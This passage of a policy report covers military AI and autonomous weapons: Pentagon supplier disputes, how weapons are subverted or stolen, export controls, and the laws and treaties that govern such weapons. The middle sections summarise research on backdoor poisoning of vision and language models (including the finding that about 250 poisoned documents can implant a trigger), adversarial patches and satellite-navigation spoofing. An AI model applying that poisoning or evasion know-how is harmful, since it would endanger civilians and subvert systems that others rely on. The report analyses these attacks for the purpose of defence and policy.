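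Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its suppliers, and her ruling limits only how it may punish a supplier that refuses its demands. That limit still matters for restraining abuse, because a company is less likely to object if it expects to lose billions of dollars for doing so.

### What other suppliers accepted

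OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract language in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows use for "all lawful purposes", subject to applicable law and established safety and oversight protocols.

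OpenAI claims that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) concludes from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that the contract probably does not. If this is right, a change in the law would change what the contract allows. This is a weakness because much of American policy on autonomous weapons is in a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

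OpenAI also relies on technical limits. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, and it operates its own safety software, which it says will let it verify that nobody crosses the red lines. Anthropic could not monitor the Pentagon's use of Claude in this way and could enforce its limits only through its contract. OpenAI's arrangement could therefore restrain abuse better, if its staff can see enough of the classified work to recognise a breach and are willing to act on one. It also seems to give a supplier more practical influence over military software than Anthropic had, which is odd given the Pentagon's stated fears.

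Neither company's red lines clearly cover decision-support systems. A model in the cloud could rank thousands of people for attack without directing an autonomous weapon, as long as an officer approved each name. Accounts of Lavender describe much the same arrangement, so the red lines might do little to prevent the best-documented form of possible abuse.

The public also has trouble checking what suppliers have agreed to. The Intercept had to sue to obtain records of the military's dealings with all four companies, which Biddle (2026) drew on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

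A supplier's refusal restrains a customer most when the customer has no other supplier. The Pentagon had others. Court filings from June show that it used a government version of xAI's Grok within Maven during operations against Iran. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. If all four companies had insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, find a less capable model or try to compel one of the companies to supply it.

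## How do hostile outsiders obtain or subvert these weapons, and what stops them?

Hostile outsiders can subvert a weapon that a state still holds, steal or capture one, or build their own from civilian parts. Cryptography protects well against forged orders, but defences against poisoned training data and deceptive images are much less reliable. Guards and access codes can prevent some thefts, though cheap drones rarely have codes. Building is the hardest to prevent, because the chips and models that can guide a small drone are sold commercially.

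### False orders, altered software and false positions

An enemy could try to turn the US Army's loitering munition against the Army by sending it a false command, altering its software or feeding it a false location.

Encryption and authentication protect orders that travel by radio. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message. In 2009, US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had intercepted video from American Predator drones, which did not encrypt it. Authentication shows that a message came from somebody who holds the secret key. The control station attaches a short code, called a tag, to each order:

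tag = function(secret key, order, message number)

The munition repeats the calculation and ignores the order if its result differs. The message number keeps an enemy from reusing a recording of a genuine order. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has about one chance in 3 × 10^38 of being right.

An attacker will therefore try to get the key, or recruit somebody who has it. Anti-tamper hardware makes the key harder to get, for instance by erasing it when someone opens the casing. Engineers can also make the munition run only software that carries a valid digital signature. But a signature only shows who approved the software, so if spies alter a supplier's code before the Army signs it, the munition will still accept it.

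Supply-chain checks look for that kind of interference. The buyer lists every component and its maker, and a second team may rebuild the program from its source code to see whether the result matches what the supplier delivered. These checks work fairly well for ordinary code but poorly for a trained model, because nobody can read through its millions of numbers and spot the ones that produce a hidden behaviour.

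Satellite navigation is a separate weakness. Its signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. In 2012, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to mislead a small civilian drone in an authorised demonstration. Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011, but how it got the drone is still disputed. An Iranian engineer said his side had tricked the drone into landing, while US officials blamed a malfunction.

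Armed forces can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate, and can check the satellite position against the weapon's own motion sensors. If a munition has flown for one minute at 40 metres per second, it has covered 2,400 metres, so a satellite position 3,000 metres from the launch point must be wrong. But motion sensors drift. An error of 1 per cent of the distance flown would be 24 metres after one minute and 240 metres after ten, so the check weakens on long flights. A camera that matches the ground against stored images can correct the drift, unless there is cloud, snow or open water below.

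When these sources disagree, the munition needs a fallback mode, such as breaking off the attack. That protects people near a false target, but it also gives the enemy a way to stop the weapon, just as an automatic shutdown after losing the radio link does.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone installs it. The Forge, an Australian Defence website, distinguishes poisoning, which happens during training, from evasion, in which an attacker shows a finished model a deceptive input. Attackers often poison a model to create a backdoor, which makes the model err when it encounters a trigger, such as a certain pattern on a vehicle. Ordinary tests will probably miss a backdoor, as they would the hidden signals that could activate secret loyalties.

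Military images are scarce, so developers often start with public datasets or models trained by others, which exposes armies to poisoning. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) measured this danger at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They collected 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, then added a small pattern to some of the training images and changed the labels so that the model would learn to call anything near the pattern a military truck.

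The attack was not very efficient. With 20 per cent of the training images poisoned, the pattern caused the intended mistake at most 10 per cent of the time. With 40 per cent poisoned, it worked up to 52 per cent of the time, but the model's score on clean images fell from 94 to about 72 out of 100, a drop that developers would probably notice. The models also mistook many clean vehicles for trucks, so the pattern may not have caused all of the apparent successes.

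Results for language models are more worrying. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 made models of every size produce gibberish when given a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text.

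The two experiments are closer than their percentages suggest. Twenty per cent of the Dutch dataset is at most 291 images, about the same number as Souly's 250 documents. The tasks also differed, since gibberish is a crude effect, and neither team tested a military system. An army with a million training images needs to know whether an attacker would have to poison a fifth of them (200,000) or only a few hundred, and neither experiment establishes this.

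Souly's result could matter sooner for decision-support software that summarises intelligence reports than for munitions, because that software may depend on language models. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026), the Pentagon pays for tools that detect fake images and video but neglects poisoned models, and it is unclear whether the department has already encountered them in its own systems.

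One safeguard is data provenance, a record of where each image came from, who labelled it and whether the file has changed since. Provenance helps engineers remove everything from a source they no longer trust, but it cannot show whether the source was honest.

Engineers can also screen the images. Liezenga and colleagues built a program that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary pictures, then flags any picture with a part it rebuilds badly. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military set, it rates the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 per cent of the time. But if poisoned images are rare, most of the images a screen flags could be clean. For example, a screen might catch 90 per cent of poisoned images and wrongly flag 10 per cent of clean ones. Among 100,000 images, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned images and 9,975 clean ones.

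False alarms do less harm here than in targeting, because engineers can discard all 10,200 flagged images. They might lose some unusual pictures that the model needs, though, and 25 poisoned images would remain. Further training on clean data may weaken the effect of those 25. Souly and colleagues found that such training gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

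States may also poison one another's training data. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* recommends that the United States use poisoning, which might cause enemy drones to misidentify American vehicles. The drones' owner would call that malicious use, but deceiving an enemy's weapons is not in itself unlawful, since the law of armed conflict permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys.

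### Deceptive patterns in physical tests

Researchers can adjust a pattern on a computer until it makes a model overlook or misclassify an object. Such patterns often work on a screen. Printed ones have to work despite the effects of ink, sunlight, distance and changing camera angles, and published tests of them have had very mixed results.

The least successful test appears in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used a drone to film a Jeep in the Californian desert, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), and ran the footage through four versions of a common detection model. They found the printed patterns "entirely ineffective", but cautioned that their tests were not comprehensive and that they had judged some results by eye.

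Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found a much larger effect. They put printed patterns on or around three real cars and filmed the cars from about 40 and 60 metres up. A detection model's average confidence that a vehicle was present fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of its normal level. However, Woo and Lee had full access to the model they attacked, which was an old one. A model can also still detect a car when its confidence is lower.

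Some of the effect in such tests may come from covering part of the vehicle, whatever the pattern. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) checked this in simulation by comparing adversarial patterns with ordinary ones of the same size. The ordinary patterns accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success against detection models.

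Shrestha and colleagues then photographed printed patterns on two toy-sized metal vehicles, at distances scaled to match a drone's view. None of the 21 attempts within the simulated range of heights succeeded. Solving (1 − p)^21 = 0.05, as for a munition's clean trials, gives an upper bound of 13 per cent on the success rate. The simulation had predicted 12 per cent, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the patterns. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. In their simulations, success depended heavily on distance. Against one model, the pattern worked on 69 per cent of vehicles seen from 19 to 30 metres, but on fewer than 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres.

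*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on consumer drones that automatically follow a person. The person being followed opened an umbrella with a deceptive pattern, which made the drone misjudge the distance and come closer. The team flew three commercial models ten times each, without access to the drones' software. One model came within 9 metres, close enough to be caught with a net gun, in 60 per cent of its flights. The other two crashed in 60 and 80 per cent of their flights.

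With only ten flights, a result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. Only one of the team's patterns worked on the commercial drones, and those drones started no more than 12 metres from the person, two of them at about 2 metres. Xie and colleagues point out that the same trick could help somebody escape a stalker's drone.

These findings apply only loosely to fielded weapons. A military munition may use heat or radar as well as a camera, and an enemy usually cannot examine its model. But a munition that dives on its target reaches the short distances where patterns work best, and an enemy who captures one intact can study its model with the kind of access that Woo and Lee had.

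DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says on its *SABER* programme page that researchers have not "practically demonstrated" these attacks in operational settings and that the risks to AI-enabled battlefield systems remain largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced a 24-month effort to attack autonomous ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported in February that BAE Systems had won a $3.9 million contract for part of the work.

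Even a pattern that works may not be worth using, because armies already have cheap ways to hide vehicles and create decoys. A tarpaulin, for example, can hide a vehicle without any knowledge of the enemy's software. Hartnett and colleagues argue that a pattern should have to outperform these existing methods.

A common defence is to require two different sensors to agree before the munition attacks. Suppose the sensors are a camera and a heat sensor, and an enemy has an independent 20 per cent chance of fooling each. To make the munition attack a bus, the enemy must fool both, and the chance of that is 4 per cent. To hide a tank, fooling either is enough, and the chance is 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent. The rule therefore protects civilians but lets more tanks escape. An army could accept that for attacks near homes and use a looser rule at sea.

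Software can also look for suspicious patterns during flight, but it has to be fast. Xie and colleagues rejected one published defence for tracking software as too slow for a drone.

### Theft, capture and transfer

Islamic State fighters captured about 2,300 Humvees when they took the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2014, Iraq's prime minister later said. Those were ordinary vehicles that anyone could drive. An army that collapses today might leave behind crates of loitering munitions.

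Outsiders can also get weapons that a state has sent to an ally, whose soldiers may sell them, lose them or pass them to a militia. The Kargu-2 appeared in Libya despite a United Nations arms embargo.

Stockpile security starts with locked depots, guards and regular counts of serial numbers, but counting becomes difficult in a war. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that officials were behind on inventories for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in sensitive equipment they had to track closely in Ukraine. The inspector general did not examine whether anyone had diverted any of the equipment. Small drones are even harder to count because units use them up every day and a thief can carry one in a rucksack.

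As a further safeguard, the United States began fitting many of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links in the 1960s. These locks keep a weapon from arming without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock has a six-digit code and allows ten attempts, a thief who guesses has one chance in 100,000 of unlocking the weapon.

Locks still depend on the people who use them. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the code for unlocking American Minuteman missiles was for years eight zeros, because commanders feared that a real code would delay a launch. The US Air Force denied this. Whether or not Blair was right, a drone crew under attack would also be tempted to avoid delay, for example by taping the code to the launcher.

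| | Nuclear weapon | Cheap attack drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Number to protect** | Thousands | Possibly millions |
| **Cost of a lock** | Tiny compared with the weapon | Perhaps a tenth of the drone's price |
| **Who needs the code** | A few people, through a dedicated network | Front-line crews who may have lost contact with headquarters |
| **What a thief can do without it** | Very little, because the lock is part of the arming system | Replace the electronics and reuse the frame and explosive |
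| **Harm from one stolen weapon** | The destruction of a city | Usually a few deaths or a wrecked vehicle |

Cost also discourages armies from locking cheap drones. Suppose a lock adds $50 to a $500 drone and an army buys a million drones, so the locks cost $50 million. If thieves take 1 per cent of the drones, or 10,000, the army pays $5,000 for each stolen drone it makes harder to use. That might be reasonable for a munition that can find people on its own, but few commanders would choose locks over the 100,000 extra drones the same money would buy.

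Remote disabling would let the owner switch off a stolen weapon. It needs a radio link, which a thief can block by keeping a drone in a metal container. An enemy would also be tempted to forge a message that can disable every drone in an army.

If a weapon's permission to fire expires automatically, the weapon will lock even when its owner cannot send it a signal. A munition might work for 72 hours after an officer renews its code, then lock itself. A militia that raided a depot would have at most three days to use what it took. But a surrounded unit that could not renew its codes would also lose the use of its munitions within three days, possibly when it needed them most. Armies could set short permissions for weapons in depots or for export, and longer ones for front-line units.

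An enemy who captures a weapon gains information even if the weapon never flies again. Engineers can encrypt the model and have the weapon erase the key after a crash. This makes it harder for the enemy to copy the software or work out how to deceive it, but doesn't stop them from taking the explosive.

### Armed groups and civilian parts

Islamic State dropped small explosives from commercial quadcopters in Iraq and Syria about a decade ago, and armed groups on several continents now use drones. Many of the civilian models they can buy already contain AI. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a SIPRI report (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), describes farming and photography drones that can navigate on their own and identify and follow people or objects. It reports that both states and non-state groups have quickly put these features to military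 use. DJI, the largest maker of commercial drones, says it opposes any combat use of its products, but both sides in Ukraine have used them on a huge scale.

The evidence that armed groups use drones is much better than the evidence that they let software choose targets. Footage of an attack rarely shows whether a pilot or a tracking program was steering. The Kargu-2 case in Libya is a poor example of an armed group using autonomous targeting, because the weapon's autonomy is disputed and the forces that reportedly used it were fighting for the government recognised by the United Nations. As of 2026, the best-documented AI assistance for armed groups is the ordinary navigation and tracking in drones they buy.

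The chips for a more capable weapon are also civilian products. The Nvidia Jetson Orin in the Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia is sold for robots and cameras. That strike was not malicious use, but Russia's purchases show that an export ban does not reliably keep such parts from a buyer. The United States and its allies have restricted exports of advanced electronics to Russia since 2022, but investigators have continued to find Western components in Russian weapons.

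Such parts often pass through several sales that look legitimate. A chip manufacturer might sell to a distributor, which sells to a trading company in a third country, which sells to someone who ships the chips to Russia. The manufacturer may have checked the distributor properly and still know nothing about the last buyer.

Customer checks also have to work every time. Suppose a chip passes through four sellers, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a false customer. Together they would stop about 94 per cent of attempts. A buyer who tried ten times would still have about a 48 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and could improve the odds by looking for careless sellers. Controls are therefore better at raising the price an army pays for thousands of chips than at keeping ten chips from a militia.

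### Computing power or measured capability?

American controls on AI have largely targeted computing power, as *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) recounts. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips above certain levels of performance. A 2023 executive order set reporting rules for models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. In January 2025, the department proposed worldwide limits on chips and trained models, but within four months it announced that it would withdraw the plan. In December 2025, the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

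Computing power is a good target for controls because officials can count chips, inspect data centres and refuse export licences, whereas they cannot see what a developer intends. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a few decisions can affect the whole market. General-purpose models have tended to improve as developers devote more computing power to them, and the most capable might help an inexperienced group carry out a cyberattack or design a biological weapon. A limit on computing power can apply before anyone knows exactly what a new model can do.

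Gupta and Reddie argue that this reasoning fails for many weapons. Ukraine's forces use image models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These models run on Jetson Orins, which are about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Gupta and Reddie also cite Zhousidun, a Chinese dataset that developers can use to train a model to find radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers.

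A chip that performs 10^14 calculations per second would perform about 10^20 in ten days. If that were enough to train a drone's vision model, the training would use about a millionth of the computing power set as the limit in the 2023 order.

Gupta and Reddie would instead measure what a system can do. For military AI, tests might measure how well a system recognises targets with a damaged sensor, or completes a task under jamming. Independent evaluators would run the tests on different combinations of data, software and chips. If an ordinary chip was enough for a dangerous task, officials would change the export limits. Gupta and Reddie would run the tests on a secure public computing facility and put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, in charge of them.

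They acknowledge that developers could tailor systems to the tests, that the testing body could become a bottleneck, and that people would disagree about what to measure. A more basic difficulty is that a militia will never submit its drone software for evaluation. Tests can show that a small chip is dangerous, but officials would still have to decide whether to restrict a product that also runs warehouse robots and farm machinery. Restricting sales would burden many honest buyers and still leave millions of similar chips in use.

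For weapons like those in this report's examples, measured capability is a better guide to risk than computing power, though neither approach provides much enforcement. Limits on computing power still make sense for the largest models, because the chips they need are scarce enough to track. Gupta and Reddie do not dismiss computing power altogether, but they object to defining danger by it.

### What civilian developers do about military use

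Companies can limit what customers do with a product. Boulanin and colleagues describe identity checks, restrictions by location, monitoring for suspicious use, and filters that remove dangerous material from a model's training data or answers. A drone maker can add geofencing, software that keeps the aircraft out of certain areas. Boston Dynamics has developed ways for its four-legged robots to detect when someone has attached a weapon to them or is firing one.

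These measures have to work against strangers, whereas the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon applied to a known customer. Companies told SIPRI that they had detected or quickly stopped many forms of misuse but could not foresee every attempt. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals had used Claude to plan and carry out parts of a large data theft and extortion scheme. Filters that are too strict block harmless requests. A company loses most of its control over a model once anyone can download it, because users can run it without the company's filters or monitoring.

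Some developers give military diversion far more attention than others. Boulanin and colleagues consulted more than 200 experts between 2022 and 2025, held six private meetings with companies and ran five workshops for graduate students.

Large AI companies do the most to prevent misuse, and many have published safety frameworks that treat use for weapons, cyberattacks or influence operations as a priority. But they apply their methods inconsistently. They also disclose few technical details, partly because a full description could help people get around the safeguards. Smaller companies often said that military use of their products was rarely a top concern and that they lacked the staff to assess it. Students often understood only superficially how their work might affect international security, and their courses seldom covered the subject.

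Boulanin and colleagues describe some of this evidence as anecdotal, and people who agree to attend a workshop on responsible innovation may be more interested in the subject than their peers. If the pattern holds, attention is weakest where it matters most for drones. A small firm that sells tracking software for farm machinery may be closer to a usable weapon than a company with a large chatbot, and it may have nobody responsible for checking who its customers are.

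### Counter-drone defence

When controls fail, the remaining safeguard is to stop the drone in the air. Defenders can jam its radio link or its satellite navigation, shoot it down, catch it in a net or send another drone to ram it. Last-mile autonomy makes jamming the radio link much less useful.

Suppose jamming stops 70 per cent of piloted drones, and guns and nets stop half of those that remain. If ten piloted drones attack, 1.5 get through on average. If the ten can finish the attack without a radio signal, jamming stops none of them and an average of five get through. The defender would have to raise the success rate of the guns and nets from 50 to 85 per cent to bring the average back to 1.5.

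A defender who has to fire $100,000 missiles at $500 drones every night will run out of money or missiles before the attacker runs out of drones. Cheap interceptor drones reduce this difference in cost. Fixed nets are even cheaper and catch drones steered by either a pilot or an onboard computer, but a city can hang them over only a few of its roads, markets and hospitals.

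## Which of the three do current laws and policies cover?

Current laws and policies mostly address misuse. They require states to check, test and limit weapons that people intend to use lawfully. Abuse is usually illegal already, but the officials who run the checks work for the governments that might commit it. Current rules address malicious use mainly through clauses on tampering and cybersecurity, and leave the rest to criminal law and export controls. In November 2026, states postponed the decision on whether to add binding rules on autonomous weapons until at least 2028.

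### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies while the state is studying, developing, buying or adopting the weapon, so lawyers should get involved before engineers settle the design.

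Each state chooses its own reviewers. Britain uses lawyers at the defence ministry's doctrine centre, while Sweden uses a panel that includes doctors and engineers. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, and lawyers from the service that wants the weapon usually conduct them. The Protocol does not require states to publish their findings, and only a minority of its more than 170 parties are known to have a formal review procedure.

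Reviewers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as is the case for blinding lasers. They then ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment, and whether a user can aim it at a military objective and limit its effects. The last question is the hardest for a loitering munition that targets armoured vehicles. To answer it, lawyers need test results that show how often the model misidentifies lorries as tanks in the places where the army expects to use the weapon.

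The lawyers who review a weapon can approve it with conditions. If the army has tested the munition thoroughly in open country but hardly at all in towns, they might approve it only for open country in daylight, with a search area of no more than five square kilometres. These conditions can prevent misuse if the crew's manual includes them or, better, the munition's software enforces them.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol explains that a state need not foresee every unlawful use of a weapon, since almost any weapon can be used unlawfully. A rifle passes the review even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. For the same reason, the munition would pass even though a commander could later load a target profile of protesters' cars.

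Legal review could stop abuse if the specification itself were unlawful, for example if it called for a model that recognises ambulances as targets. But the lawyers work for the ministry that wrote the specification, and the ministry might never disclose their objection. Review does even less to prevent malicious use. Lawyers might reject a munition that an enemy could easily redirect, but the conditions they set for a weapon's use will not restrain someone who steals it.

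Software updates can also make a legal review out of date. Suppose a review takes six weeks and engineers update the model every week. By the time the lawyers sign, crews are using a version six updates newer than the one the lawyers examined. Lawyers could instead approve a range of changes in advance. A new version might then go to crews without another review, but only if its list of targets stayed the same and its measured error rate in each approved setting stayed below a stated limit. This would work only if the army retested each version well enough to notice when the error rate exceeded the limit.

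It is also unclear whether targeting software needs a review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". That could include a program that ranks people for attack, but a state could classify it as an intelligence tool instead. Israel, which uses Lavender, has not joined the Protocol.

### Approval under Directive 3000.09

The US directive on autonomy in weapons adds a policy review to the legal one. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies.

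| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| **Who approves** | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| **Human judgment** | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | The controls, training and doctrine allow it in practice |
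| **Failures and tampering** | The design reduces the risk and consequences of failure, hacking and tampering | The finished weapon has those protections |
| **Testing** | There is a plan for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | The tests have shown that the weapon is reliable and effective |
| **Law** | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

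Before development begins, officials also check that the weapon is designed to attack only within the time and area its users intend. Before fielding it, they check that operators can understand its display and switch it on and off.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this senior review. Supervised autonomous weapons are exempt if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The 2023 version of the directive added an exemption for supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles in the field. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers, are also exempt.

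The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense for a Phalanx gun facing a missile. But it would probably also cover a Patriot battery that defends a base in automatic mode, so senior officials might never review the kind of system that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The directive's general requirements for testing, training and legal review would still apply.

Whether a drone qualifies for the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons may depend on a software setting. Just Security describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, although the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If the drone has an autonomous mode that the Army promises not to use, the senior officials should review it. If the manufacturer leaves that mode out and offers it later as an update,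 the drone may reach the troops before those officials review it.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, so Hegseth's board for removing obstacles to AI might be able to waive parts of it too.

The directive is a fairly thorough safeguard against misuse, and its rules on tampering address some malicious use, but it does little to prevent abuse. Approval comes from officials who report to the defence secretary, and they examine a weapon's design and intended use, not the orders a commander later gives. The directive would not cover an American version of Lavender, because it would be stand-alone decision-support software.

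### Has the Pentagon revised the directive?

On June 5, 2026, Donald Trump signed the memorandum that ordered an update, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The 90-day deadline therefore expired on September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

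The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* says the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Such systems should resist a hacker or a disloyal technician, but they would also carry out an unlawful order from the top of that chain unless the update adds some other restraint.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make the directive's main requirements law, which would keep the Pentagon from dropping them on its own. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed this in its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, finished on June 10. Besides the rules on supervision and intervention, the draft would require weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to the Arms Control Association. It would also write the directive's review process into law, set criteria for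 testing, and create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The incident record would help armies find misuse and malfunctions. The targeting records could help expose abuse if someone outside the chain of command could read them. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds.

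The draft also bans the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill on June 2. Senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly also introduced bills, Kelly's together with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's draft largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. It is less specific than the other Democratic senators' proposals about domestic surveillance, a likely route to abuse.

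None of this was law by early December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on December 8, based on its own June draft and the version the House passed on July 22. The committee's announcement does not mention the autonomy rules. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the same date includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, which is a much narrower subject. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not yet settled all their differences.

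The Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to an internal memo that Vincent obtained.

### British policy

Britain has no close equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, sets out five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the reduction of bias and harm. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

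That promise is hard to test because the British government has not adopted an official definition of an autonomous weapon. A House of Lords committee recommended one in 2023, but ministers declined. The American directive permits more, but it is clearer, so a reader can work out whether a given munition needs approval. In Britain, much depends on what officials consider appropriate in the context.

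British rules are also broader because a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, covers military AI in general, not only weapons. It requires defence organisations to name a senior officer responsible for AI and assess the ethical risks of each project. A program that recommends targets would therefore need an assessment even if the ministry did not consider it part of a weapon, so the British policy covers misuse of decision-support systems better.

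Neither policy would stop a government that wanted to abuse its weapons, because each government can rewrite its own policy without a vote in Parliament or Congress. But Britain, unlike the United States, is bound by Article 36 and belongs to the International Criminal Court, so a British minister cannot remove every restraint by changing policy.

### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

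The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It isn't legally binding. Endorsing states agree to review weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses such as weapons, reduce unintended bias, and make sure their own defence personnel can audit how a system was built. They also agree to give each system a well-defined use, test it for that use throughout its life, and train its users to understand its limits and resist automation bias. Finally, they agree to include safeguards that let people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

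Almost every measure in the Declaration addresses misuse or malfunction. Oversight by senior officials might also stop a rogue officer, but not the senior officials themselves. The Declaration covers malicious use mainly through the promise to test a system's security. It has no inspectors or deadlines, and an army that breaks a promise faces no penalty.

The REAIM summits have produced similar commitments with shrinking support. About 60 states endorsed each of the first two documents, at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the third document, Pathways to Action. The United States endorsed the first two documents but not the third, and China endorsed only the first.

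The Spanish text is more practical than its predecessors. Its advice on approved uses could prevent misuse, and its advice on data poisoning deals with malicious use. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, whose armies have a real interest in these weapons, endorsed the text, though they may ignore its advice.

### The experts' text of September 2026

Talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2023 its members asked a group of government experts to agree on "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's Dutch chair revised a draft for almost three years. According to a United Nations transcript, the group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026.

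The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous winter, described such a weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The September version adds that the weapon must be able to cause death, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). That version excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the time of the strike. It therefore probably excludes a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot has picked, and a strike on a person whom Lavender recommended and an officer approved.

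The experts agreed that states should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, and that responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. States should suitably limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should also act against biased data and automation bias.

These measures against misuse are sensible but leave out a good deal. The *CCW Report*, published by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, records complaints made in January that the draft no longer included language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The ICRC pointed out that the final elements mostly restate general principles of humanitarian law and contain no agreed prohibitions specific to these weapons.

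Some states that accepted the text also tried to limit its legal effect. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". It added that the text did not require constant human control and should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

Other states wanted to go further. More than 70 would accept the group's work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had said so in a joint statement.

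### The November 2026 review conference

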